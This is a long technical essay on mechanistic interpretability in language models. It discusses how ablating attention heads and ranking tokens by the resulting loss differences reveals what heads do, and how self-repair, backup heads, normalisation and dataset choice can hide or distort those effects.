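One head can handle months as well as numbers because the model's representations of the two partly overlap. Gould's group applied a sparse autoencoder to the output of the first MLP layer and found features that numbers with the same last digit tend to share. The feature for 2 is present in "32", and also in "February", "second" and "twelve". In one experiment, they subtracted the feature for 5 from the model's representation of "fifth" and added the feature for 7. The head then favoured "eighth" over the other ordinals.

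When the new digit was larger than the old one, such swaps worked in 89% of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They worked much less well when it was smaller, because the head's weights favour later items in a sequence. They didn't work for days or letters, so the head must use other information to count those.

### What the same head does in ordinary text

The researchers then ablated L12H0 on their 128 passages from The Pile. They used four tests to sort the positions from their loss analysis and the "winning" cases from their logit analysis, where removing any other head lowered the correct token's logit less:

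| Behaviour | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Successor | The correct token is the next item after one of the five tokens to which the head attends most |
| Acronym | The correct token is an acronym, and its last letter is the first letter of the most-attended token |
| Copying | The correct token has already occurred and is one of the five most-attended tokens |
| Greater-than | The successor test fails, but the correct token comes later in an ordered sequence than one of the five most-attended tokens |

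Successors accounted for 38.2% of the loss reduction. The other three behaviours made up 33.1%, and the remaining 28.7% came from tokens that passed none of the tests. The greater-than cases are consistent with the weights, which favour all later items, not just the next one. The copying share is harder to interpret because the researchers don't report a background rate.

These are the five examples with the largest loss differences:

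- "low-dose administration of 14- and", followed by "15"
- "in the second round, let's get it to the", followed by "third"
- "for 1) investigators to ask the missionaries,", followed by "2"
- "You are using Microsoft Test Manager (", followed by "MT"
- "known as the Medical Research Council Technology (", followed by "MR"

A test built around counting would have missed the last two. The researchers' test on the weights used only items from ordered sequences, so the score would be the same whatever the head did with "Test" or "Research". Likewise, ablating the head on prompts such as "If this is January, the next is" could confirm that it counts, but not show that it does anything else. Ranking tokens by how much their loss rises doesn't require a guess about what the head does.

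The winning cases show that the head raises the acronyms' logits. The researchers print five of these cases, including "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (", followed by "GS", and "access points (", followed by "AP". In all four acronym examples, the token ends with the initial of a word in the name, such as the T of "Test" in "MT". The head may therefore supply only the last letter of the token, while other components supply the rest. Checking the weights could settle this, but the researchers don't report doing so for acronyms.

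Both jobs can also be relevant in the same context. Gould's group point out that the next token after "the First Limited Corporation" could plausibly be "Second" or "FLC". It would therefore be too simple to say that this head counts in some texts and abbreviates in others.

### Which effect did the researchers remove?

The main text of the paper seems to describe the ablation backwards. In its account, the researchers replaced the head's output with its mean, then took the mean out at the end of the model and put the original output back. That would restore the head's direct path to the logits and ablate only its effect through later components. An appendix defines the indirect effect this way, and successors account for only 6.5% of the loss reduction under that ablation. The 38.2% must therefore come from removing the direct effect, which is also what the main text calls the method.

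The appendix makes it possible to compare the results for each kind of effect:

| Effect removed | Replacement | Successor | Acronym, copying and greater-than together | None of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Mean | 38.2% | 33.1% | 28.7% |
| Direct | Resample | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| Total | Mean | 27% | 26.6% | 46.4% |
| Total | Resample | 30% | 23.7% | 46.3% |
| Indirect | Mean | 6.5% | 23.8% | 69.7% |
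| Indirect | Resample | 5.8% | 21.7% | 72.5% |

The last column in each row below the first is the remainder, assuming no token passed two tests. Mean and resample ablation give similar results, but measuring direct rather than total effect changes them a lot. The four behaviours account for about 70% of the head's direct help to the model, but only a little over half of its total help. Most of what the head contributes through later components comes from other behaviours that the four tests don't identify.

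The loss analysis shows that the model is often counting where the head helps. To find out whether the head also helps wherever the model counts, Gould and colleagues collected 64 passages from The Pile in which the next token continues a numbered or lettered list. One passage has a footnote that begins "[9] Minutes" and stops where "10" should follow. L12H0 was the winning head in all 64.

They describe this as evidence that the head is necessary for numbered lists. That is a little too strong, because a win means only that removing this head worsens the prediction of the correct number more than removing any other head does, and the model could still get the number right without it.

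### Averages over groups of tokens

Reading the top of a ranking works well when a head has strong effects on a few tokens, but badly when the effects are weak and spread over many. Suppose removing a head raises the loss by an average of 0.02 nats on words that start a sentence. Hardly any of these words would get near the top of the list. But if the loss differences on these words have a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats, the average over 10,000 of them has a standard error of only 0.002 nats, so the effect would be easy to detect in the average.

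The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the groups beforehand. Comparing nouns with verbs, for example, would not have revealed L12H0's effect on acronyms. Groups are most useful when there is a reason to expect a difference between them, or when they are already available, like the source of a text or the position of a token.

### Code and prose

Guo, Pai and colleagues (*Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, 2024) grouped loss differences by the source of the text to test an idea about heads that seem to do nothing. A head with nothing to contribute must still attend somewhere, and many heads then attend to the first token. That token's value vector is very small, so these heads add almost nothing to the residual stream. Guo's group call such a head dormant on that text and active on text where it attends to something relevant, and they suggest that many heads switch between the two.

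The researchers first saw this in a one-layer transformer with a single head, where they already knew what the head should do. They trained it on artificial text where each character usually depends only on the one before it. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), however, the text repeats the character that came just before the trigger. The head attended to that character at the triggers and to the first token elsewhere. When the researchers zeroed the attention layer's output, the loss on the repeated characters rose above what random guessing would give, while the loss on the others didn't change.

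Zeroing the value vectors of one head in Llama 2-7B, L16H25, raised the loss sharply on GitHub text but hardly at all on Wikipedia text, both taken from the open training dataset RedPajama. The head also attended mainly to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on GitHub text, which is consistent with the difference in loss. Averaging the loss over a mixed corpus could easily hide such a head's effect.

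Guo and colleagues report that many other heads also depend on the context, and that they picked this one because its conditions are easy to interpret, so it may not be typical. The result shows where the head matters but not what it does there. GitHub files differ from Wikipedia articles in their brackets, indentation and repeated variable names, and the head could respond to any of these. The obvious next steps would be to rank the GitHub tokens by loss difference and to test the head on prose comments inside code files and on code inside encyclopedia articles.

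Repeating the test with mean ablation would also be useful. On Wikipedia the head is dormant and already writes almost nothing, so the small effect of zeroing it there doesn't show that zeroing is harmless. On GitHub, part of the rise in loss could come from removing a constant output, which mean ablation would keep if the mean were computed over code.

A 2025 follow-up, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, removed sets of heads, choosing a new set for each input. It compared 12 measures for identifying inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The researchers zeroed the heads each measure picked out, then measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. On average, they could zero more than 12% of a model's heads and keep its accuracy within 1% of the original.

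The average length of a head's output, relative to the other heads in its layer, was the best measure for identifying inactive heads in 8 of the 14 models and among the best three in 13. Measuring attention to the first token, as Guo's group did, missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. A head can also produce a short output by spreading its attention over several tokens with small value vectors, and measuring attention to the first token doesn't detect this.

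These results give some support to the first suggestion on Nanda's list, that the length of a head's output could show where the head is active. Recording the length during the clean run takes little extra compute, so it could serve as a filter before an ablation. But the follow-up didn't measure the loss on each token. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so a head that mattered only for the wording of ordinary text would have looked inactive.

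### Numbers, words and punctuation

Adler and colleagues got their figures on numbers, word starts and punctuation by removing 20 of the 768 dimensions from the output of five heads in GPT-2 small (L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7), rather than by removing whole heads.

The researchers found the five heads by predicting what every head in the model would output if it could not respond to the particular context. The prediction uses the head's average attention between each pair of token types and the average value vector of each type. These five were among the seven heads whose real output differed most from the prediction. For a given token type, almost all the variation in the five heads' output depended on the token's position in the text.

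Three of the five heads attend mostly to the marker that opens the text. The amount of attention on the marker changes smoothly with position, and in L1H3 position explains 99.6% of the variation. The marker's value vector is always the same, so how much of it the head adds depends on position, and later heads can use this to estimate position. A head that looks dormant because it attends mainly to the first token can therefore still do something useful.

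Removing the 20 dimensions from the five heads raised the average loss by 0.0117 nats. As controls, Adler's group removed the same dimensions from other heads in layer 1, which raised the loss by 0.0003 nats, and 20 random dimensions from the five heads, which raised it by 0.0011 nats. The damage is therefore specific to what the five heads write about position. Attention changed most in the layer 2 heads, so at least part of the effect is indirect, and a ranking by direct effect could miss that part.

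The controls are averages over all tokens, so they don't show how much the loss on one kind of token would change if the researchers removed something irrelevant. This matters less for numbers and word starts, where the loss rose by 0.028 and 0.016 nats, than for punctuation and word endings, where it changed little.

The group with the largest average may not account for most of the effect. Suppose 70% of tokens start a word and 3% are inside numbers. Word starts would then contribute about 0.011 of the 0.0117 nats, and numbers less than 0.001. So "these heads help with numbers" would describe where they help most per token, but very little of their total effect.

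The 0.028 nats could come from a small rise in loss on every number or a large rise on a few, such as the entries in long numbered lists. Ranking the tokens in the group by their rise in loss would show which.

Using the same comparison with predicted output, Adler and colleagues found four heads that nobody had described before, and read the passages where each one's output was most unusual. The passages for L6H8 contain phrases such as "as quickly as I could", and those for L8H3 contain lists and repeated constructions. For L9H8, the unusual part of the output pointed towards words related to the document's topic in all eight passages. Adler and colleagues don't claim that these descriptions are complete. An unusual output doesn't necessarily improve the prediction, so ablating the heads and measuring the loss on similar phrases would be a useful check.

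### Early and late tokens

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the gap between a model's losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Many researchers instead use the term to mean learning a task from examples in the prompt, such as answering "bad" after "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether the same heads are responsible for both.

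One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To score a head as a function-vector head, the researchers averaged its output over normal prompts for a task, inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot: slow, fast: cold", and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both this score and the induction score. But the two scores are related, since function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads.

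Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its mean. To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, they also ran a version that left in place the top 2% of heads of the other kind. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They also measured the difference between the losses on the 50th and 500th tokens in 10,000 texts from The Pile.

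Removing function-vector heads clearly lowered accuracy on the tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads were kept. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the gap in loss between early and late tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although this difference between the two kinds of head shrank as models got larger.

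However, the gap can be a misleading measure of a head's importance because it is a difference between two losses. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.3 nats at every position, the gap doesn't change. If another raises the loss by 0.1 nats on the 50th token and 0.2 on the 500th, the gap shrinks by 0.1, even though this ablation does less damage than the first at both positions.

Something similar happens in real models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations and plotted the rise in loss at each position, up to the 4,096th token. They compared three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design, each 36 layers deep. The first was an ordinary transformer, the second started with four layers and grew by repeatedly duplicating some of them during training, and the third ran the same block of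 eight layers twice.

The plot shows the effect of removing 9% of the heads in each model, or roughly 50 heads in the ordinary one. On early tokens other than the first few, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did. At later positions, the rise from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off, while the rise from removing induction heads kept growing. Induction heads eventually became more important in the grown and looped models, but function-vector heads remained more important in the ordinary model, even for late tokens.

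Yet in all three models, removing induction heads reduced the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. In the ordinary model, a researcher who looked only at the gap would conclude that induction heads matter more for predicting text, even though removing function-vector heads does more damage at both positions. The gap measures only how much the damage grows with position, so the size of the damage has to be read from the plot.

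The growing effect of induction heads makes sense, because tokens later in a text are more likely to have occurred before. The effect of function-vector heads is harder to explain. Ordinary web text rarely contains a series of worked examples, but removing these heads raises the loss on it from early on. The heads may have other uses in ordinary text, or replacing their outputs with means may itself raise the loss. Yin and Steinhardt took their means from prompts with worked examples, and if they used the same means on The Pile, the replacement outputs wouldn't have matched the text. But they got similar results with other kinds of ablation.

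Neither study examined which tokens became harder to predict. Each also removed many heads at once, so a few of them could cause most of the effect. To find out what the function-vector heads do in ordinary text, researchers could ablate them one at a time and look at which tokens near the start of each passage show the largest rise in loss.

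## Does a small loss difference mean the head is not needed?

A head can have a small loss difference on a token either because it does little there or because other parts of the model make up for its absence, which is called self-repair. Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John.

### From backup heads to whole layers

Wang and colleagues found three heads that copy the right name into the prediction. To check that they hadn't missed any, they removed all three at once. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads started to raise the right name's score. They called the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal backup heads. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like the original three, and the others did related things, such as copying both names equally.

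Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The lead fell 11%, from 2.57 logits to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Wang's group guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so would favor models with spare parts. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. They removed one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and tracked the logit of the model's top prediction. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to that logit, and some late MLP layers that normally lower it lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about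 70% of the lost logit.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a much bigger change than removing one head, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair on a token as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

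where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when they ablate the head, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it removes all of that. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The result can also be negative. If the head had a positive direct effect and removing it lowers the logit by more than that effect, later components must have depended on the head's output. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage. Their measure gives only the net effect of repair and breakage, so a value of zero could mean that later components did not react or that the two cancelled out.

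Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less on average than the head's direct effect, which indicates self-repair. They then compared seven models, from Pythia-160M to LLaMA-7B. A head's direct effect is small on most tokens, so they averaged its self-repair over only the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across these models, while early layers tended to show breakage.

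The repair is usually partial, and its size varies a lot between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it overshoots, and the correct token's logit rises when the head is removed. For one head in Pythia-410M, L20H14, the change in the logit had no clear relationship to the head's direct effect on the token. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may repair this head almost completely. Some of the variation between tokens probably comes from the randomness of resample ablation.

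Some kinds of head seem to have no substitute. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that previous-token heads and induction heads don't appear to be self-repaired.

### A shorter residual stream

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which contains no heads or neurons. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, so everything that remains in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

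Rushing and Nanda derived the effect for a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. Attention and MLP run in parallel in these models, so only the normalisation comes after such a head:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale is enough to produce about as much self-repair as in Rushing and Nanda's example.

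They measured the ratio for L11H2 in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. Among the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, $S/S'$ was above 1 for 90.66% of them with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even on tokens where the head had been helping.

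Across models, this kind of repair averaged around 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. In places they also describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Normalisation affects a ranking by loss less than you might expect from these numbers, because it scales up the wrong tokens' logits too. If the correct token has a logit of 15 and its only serious rival has 14, a ratio of 1.02 raises the first by 0.30 and the second by 0.28, which lowers the loss by only about 0.005 nats. If the rival were ahead, the same scaling would raise the loss slightly. So the effect of removing a head can look well repaired by the logit measure even when the loss difference is large.

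### Neurons and heads that stop pushing back

Some later components normally counteract a head, and they do so less when the head is ablated. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath's group had seen this in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to small sets of neurons. They ablated L30H8 in LLaMA-7B and examined the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP layer. On over 40% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of that effect.

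The neurons that do the repair differ from one text to another. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some adding to the repair and others reducing it. Picking out the largest changes on each token therefore makes the repair look more concentrated than it is, and the top few can add up to more than the total repair.

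Copy-suppression heads also compensate for the removal of a copying head, because they then have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small and added up how much each later component's contribution to the right name's lead changed. L10H7 and L11H10, which suppress the right name, accounted for 39% of the repair, though this figure applies only to the two-name sentences. The two heads can also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is removed, the word it would have suppressed remains a strong candidate, so L11H10 suppresses it more.

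The backup heads do the reverse. They attend less to a name while the original heads are copying it. When those heads are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. McDougall's group tested whether they respond to how strongly the model is already predicting the name, as the copy-suppression heads partly do. Removing that signal from their input made little difference for most backup heads, so those heads must use other information.

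Rushing and Nanda speculate that such heads exist because several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job, and the first one to do it also signals that it is done. They found some support for this in GPT-2 medium, where feeding one head's output back into its own input weakened its direct effect. They also saw the "backup" heads copying names in ordinary text without any ablation, which suggests that these heads are a working part of the intact model and just happen to be inactive in the two-name sentences.

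### A substitute or a brake?

When a head is removed, a later component may take over its role or stop counteracting it. Both can produce exactly the same self-repair, but they have different implications for whether the model needs the head. McGrath and colleagues draw this distinction with a toy model. The table uses invented numbers for a head that adds 1 to the correct token's logit.

| Later component | Its contribution in the clean run | Its contribution without the head | Change in the logit if only the head is removed | If both are removed | If the head is removed and the later component is held at its clean value |
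|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Brake | −0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1 |

The self-repair is 0.7 in both rows. With a substitute, the head supplies a full logit in the clean run, and the model could get most of it elsewhere. With a brake, the head and the later component together supply only 0.3, so the small effect of removing the head is an accurate measure of what the head achieves in the clean run. Removing both components distinguishes the two cases.

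### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2019 and 2023. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) looked for self-repair in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

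Ahmad's group changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, instead of simply removing it. For 68 of the 81 components tested, the contribution changed roughly along a straight line. If later components switched on only once the signal was lost, their contributions would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of the 68, 52 contributed more to the right verdict as the signal weakened, and the other 16 contributed less.

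Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is a reaction already built into the normal model and that ablation only reveals it. The straight lines are good evidence against an emergency mechanism. They don't show whether a component is a substitute or a brake, because a component that contributes nothing in the clean run and steadily more as the signal weakens also gives a straight line. The study covers one task, and the researchers selected later components whose weights favour or oppose words related to truth and falsehood, so the 52 to 16 ratio may not hold elsewhere.

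Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda's higher figure, because swapping a signal for its opposite may not reduce the norm of the residual stream the way removal does.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in unablated models. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between the vectors from neighbouring layers is about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed how much a layer wrote, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. The pattern is absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

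This is a reason to be careful about applying results from GPT-2 small to newer models. If the correction also applies to the output of single heads, part of any head's contribution would disappear one layer later, and ablating the head would remove the correction too. This is a guess, because Patrawala's group measured whole layers. They also found more corrections on numbers, dates and punctuation than on ordinary English words, so a ranking by loss difference could understate what heads do on tokens of those three kinds.

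### Reading the ranking

A high rank is good evidence that the model needed the head on that token, given the rest of the model and what replaced the head's output. A low rank is harder to interpret. The head may have done nothing on that token, another component may have made up for its removal, a later component may normally cancel its output, or the model may have given the token such a high probability that the loss could hardly rise.

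Repair varies between tokens, so it can also affect which of a head's jobs a reader sees. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit in both prose and computer code, but another head can do the same job in prose. The top of the list will then consist of code, because that is where the head has no substitute, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the head is specialised for code.

Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair often won't change which ones a researcher identifies as important. This is less reassuring for a ranking of tokens for a single head, because differences in repair between tokens can change their order.

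Heads sometimes look redundant only because the experiment counts changed answers instead of measuring probabilities or logits. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that process both images and text when the image conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed some of the model's answers, but for 85.5% of those examples, ablating any one head alone did not change the answer. Individual ablations still reduced the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits.

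### Finding the heads that self-repair hides

The quickest check is to rank all the tokens by direct effect and read the ones where the direct effect is large but the loss difference is small. This ranking misses heads that work through later heads, and it exaggerates the importance of a head whose output a later component nearly always cancels.

**Removing heads together** can show whether they replace each other. If two heads do, removing both should do much more damage than removing either one. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name-copying heads and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate ablations. It is hard to know which heads to combine, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs. Testing every pair would take about 14 hours at the speed assumed earlier (12 minutes for all 144 single ablations on a million tokens), and testing every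 group of three would take four weeks.

Gong's method avoids this search by starting from heads the researcher already knows about. It measures how much ablating each of the other heads changes the logits, first with the known heads in place and then with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much that effect grows. On the two-name sentences, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. When the researchers started instead from other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method depends on removing the right heads.

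The results were weaker elsewhere. Across 12 tests involving several kinds of head, the ranking had an average correlation of 0.12 with a separate measure of how much repair each head did. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests, so the method finds a real signal, but one too weak to reliably identify a particular substitute.

For a ranked list of tokens, the program can find candidate heads with less compute. It records every later head's direct effect on the correct token in the clean and ablated runs, then lists the heads whose effect increased. This needs no extra runs. A similar comparison did even better than Gong's method on the two-name sentences, at 97%, but it required knowing which two names to compare. In ordinary text, the correct token is known, but the main token competing with it may not be.

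Removing two heads together can raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, even without self-repair. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit of a token that has a probability of 0.99, and neither head's effect depends on the other. Removing one raises the loss by 0.06 nats, but removing both raises it by 0.43, over three times the sum, because the loss saturates when the probability is near 1. In logits, the two effects add up to 4. Testing for a substitute with logits is therefore safer, and the loss can then be used to judge how much it matters.

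The third option is to **freeze some later components** at their clean values while ablating the head. Gong's group first removed the three name-copying heads, then held the eight backups at their normal outputs. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.57 logits, which shows that the backups' reaction had been supporting it. But like pattern-preserving ablation, freezing can hide what a head does through later heads that normally use its output. It also can't distinguish a substitute from a brake, as the table shows.

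Freezing only the normalisation is a milder choice. The program reuses each normalisation's scale from the clean run and lets all the heads and MLP layers react as usual. In GPT-2 small, this requires storing 25 numbers per token. When Gong and colleagues did this, about 80% of the growth in the backup heads' effect remained, while the growth in other heads' effect mostly disappeared, so the backups became easier to find. The loss from such a run comes from a slightly artificial model, because the scale no longer matches the residual stream. It therefore works best as a second measurement on tokens where the direct effect and the ordinary loss difference disagree.

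## Do the highest-ranked tokens show everything a head does?

The highest-ranked tokens often don't show everything a head does. The strongest examples may share a pattern that weaker ones lack, and the head may have other jobs that affect the loss less or rarely come up in the chosen text. Several heads may also share a job, so removing any one of them shows little of it. Other methods can reveal some of what a ranking by loss misses, but they are also incomplete.

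### An illusion found in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested the practice of describing a neuron from its strongest examples. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four sources through BERT. For each neuron in a random set from the final layer, they listed the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about what a song means. Its top sentences from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset began with a date and described historical events. Those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each list was convincing, and a researcher who had seen only one would probably have accepted the explanation it suggested.

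To find out how common this was, the researchers had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was a neuron's top ten or a random sample. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top tens, compared with 14% of the random samples. But the pattern often changed with the source of the sentences, and a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. The researchers also ranked sentences by random combinations of neurons, and 82% of those top tens had a pattern too, although there is no reason to expect BERT to use a random combination for anything in particular.

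Bolukbasi's group thinks the illusion has several causes. Each source covers a narrow range of English, and BERT represents the sources so differently that a simple classifier can tell them apart. A neuron's top sentences therefore come from a different region of BERT's representation space for each source. BERT also represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will resemble each other. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per list and another 1.6.

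Some of what the neurons encoded was consistent. For about a quarter of word-neuron pairs, the word's frequency within a single source rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation. This held across all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. The researchers argue that top-ten lists are a poor way to find these relationships, because ten sentences usually have several other things in common.

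### Does a ranking by loss have the same problem?

Part of the illusion shouldn't carry over to ranking tokens by loss difference. A high activation shows only that a sentence lies far along some direction, which may have no effect on the output, so random combinations of neurons could produce convincing lists. A large loss difference shows that the prediction depended on the head, at least given what replaced its output. Removing an arbitrary direction usually doesn't produce a large loss difference, as with the random dimensions in Adler's control experiment.

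But the choice of text matters just as much for loss. Guo's group found a head in Llama 2-7B that mattered on GitHub text and hardly at all on Wikipedia, so a ranking based only on Wikipedia would not have shown its main use. The top tokens can also share a topic that is unrelated to what the head does. If a head helps to continue numbered lists, and most of the numbered lists in the corpus are recipes, the top tokens will mostly come from recipes, and a reader may conclude that the head is about food.

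A reader can also mistake one job for several. An induction head's highest-ranked tokens might be variable names in code, characters' names in novels and place names in an encyclopedia. A reader who describes these by topic will think that the head has three jobs, when where it attends and which logits it raises would show that it does the same thing in all three. The description should therefore be based on what the head reads and writes rather than on the topics of the passages.

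Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend running the analysis on several datasets, which for a head means making a separate ranking for each kind of text. Their blind comparison would also be worth copying, but random tokens would be too easy a control. Any ranking by loss increase favours tokens that the model can't predict confidently once a head is removed, and such tokens may have things in common whichever head it is. The top tokens for a different head in the same layer would make a better control, because removing that head also raised their loss a lot.

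### One head with several jobs

In 2023, researchers studied head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4) of a small four-layer attention-only model trained on web text and code. They already knew that it acted as an induction head in one part of a certain kind of prompt and mostly attended to the previous token in another part. To see what else it did, they collected its attention weights on 5,000 texts from the training data. This gave about 5 million rows, each showing how the head spread its attention from one position.

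A program assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the attention. The most common behaviour was attending to the last few tokens. The next most common was inactivity, in which the head attends only to the markers at the start and end of a text. A large share of rows fitted no category. For two kinds of token that start an indented line of code, about 87% of rows fitted none. The researchers think the head was attending to an earlier line with a larger indentation in most of these cases.

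They then tested three behaviours by ablation. For each one, they wrote artificial code prompts with an obvious next token. At one position at a time, they forced the head to attend only to the marker that opens the text:

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct token ranked first, clean | Correct token ranked first, ablated | Average probability, clean | Average probability, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
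| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Attending to a line with a larger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Ablating the head caused large damage at the position where it was showing the behaviour in question, but had a small or negligible effect at other positions. This is good evidence that the model uses the head in at least three ways. But the researchers designed the prompts to bring out these behaviours, so the results don't show how often each one matters in ordinary text.

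The ratios of the average probabilities correspond to loss differences of about 1.1 nats for induction, 1.6 for indentation and 0.8 for the previous tokens. If ordinary text gave similar numbers, indentation would dominate the top of a ranking by loss, even though the head most often attends to recent tokens.

A job can even account for most of a head's usefulness and be absent from the top of the list. Suppose a head does two jobs, and removing it raises the loss by 2 nats on one token in 1,000 because of the first job and by 0.2 nats on one token in 25 because of the second. The top 0.1% of tokens will show only the first job, which contributes 0.002 nats per token on average. The second job contributes 0.008, or 80% of the total. If we instead sampled tokens in proportion to their loss difference, about 80% of the sample would show the second job.

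Kadem and Zheng argue that ablating a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once, so the ablation shows that the head matters but not what it does. This is a strong objection to using an average loss or a benchmark score. It applies less to a list of tokens, because different functions will usually matter on different tokens. It still applies when two functions affect the prediction of the same token, because the loss difference combines their effects.

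### How common are heads like this?

Researchers call a head polysemantic if it does several unrelated jobs. Kissane and colleagues estimate that this is true of at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small, based on their sparse autoencoders for each layer's attention output. Each autoencoder reads the 12 heads' outputs placed end to end, so every feature it learned has a separate slice for each head. If $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, the head's share of the feature is

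$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

For each of the 144 heads, one of the researchers inspected the ten features in which the head had the largest share. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. In L8H1, for example, they all involved copying a preposition from earlier in the text. The features of the other 130 heads (90%) didn't seem to belong together.

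The team checked one of these heads, L10H2, without using the autoencoder. Its features had suggested that it copies digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and predicts the random characters at the end of shortened web links. They wrote prompts for both tasks and ablated each head in layer 10. On both tasks, removing L10H2 raised the average loss more than removing any other head in the layer.

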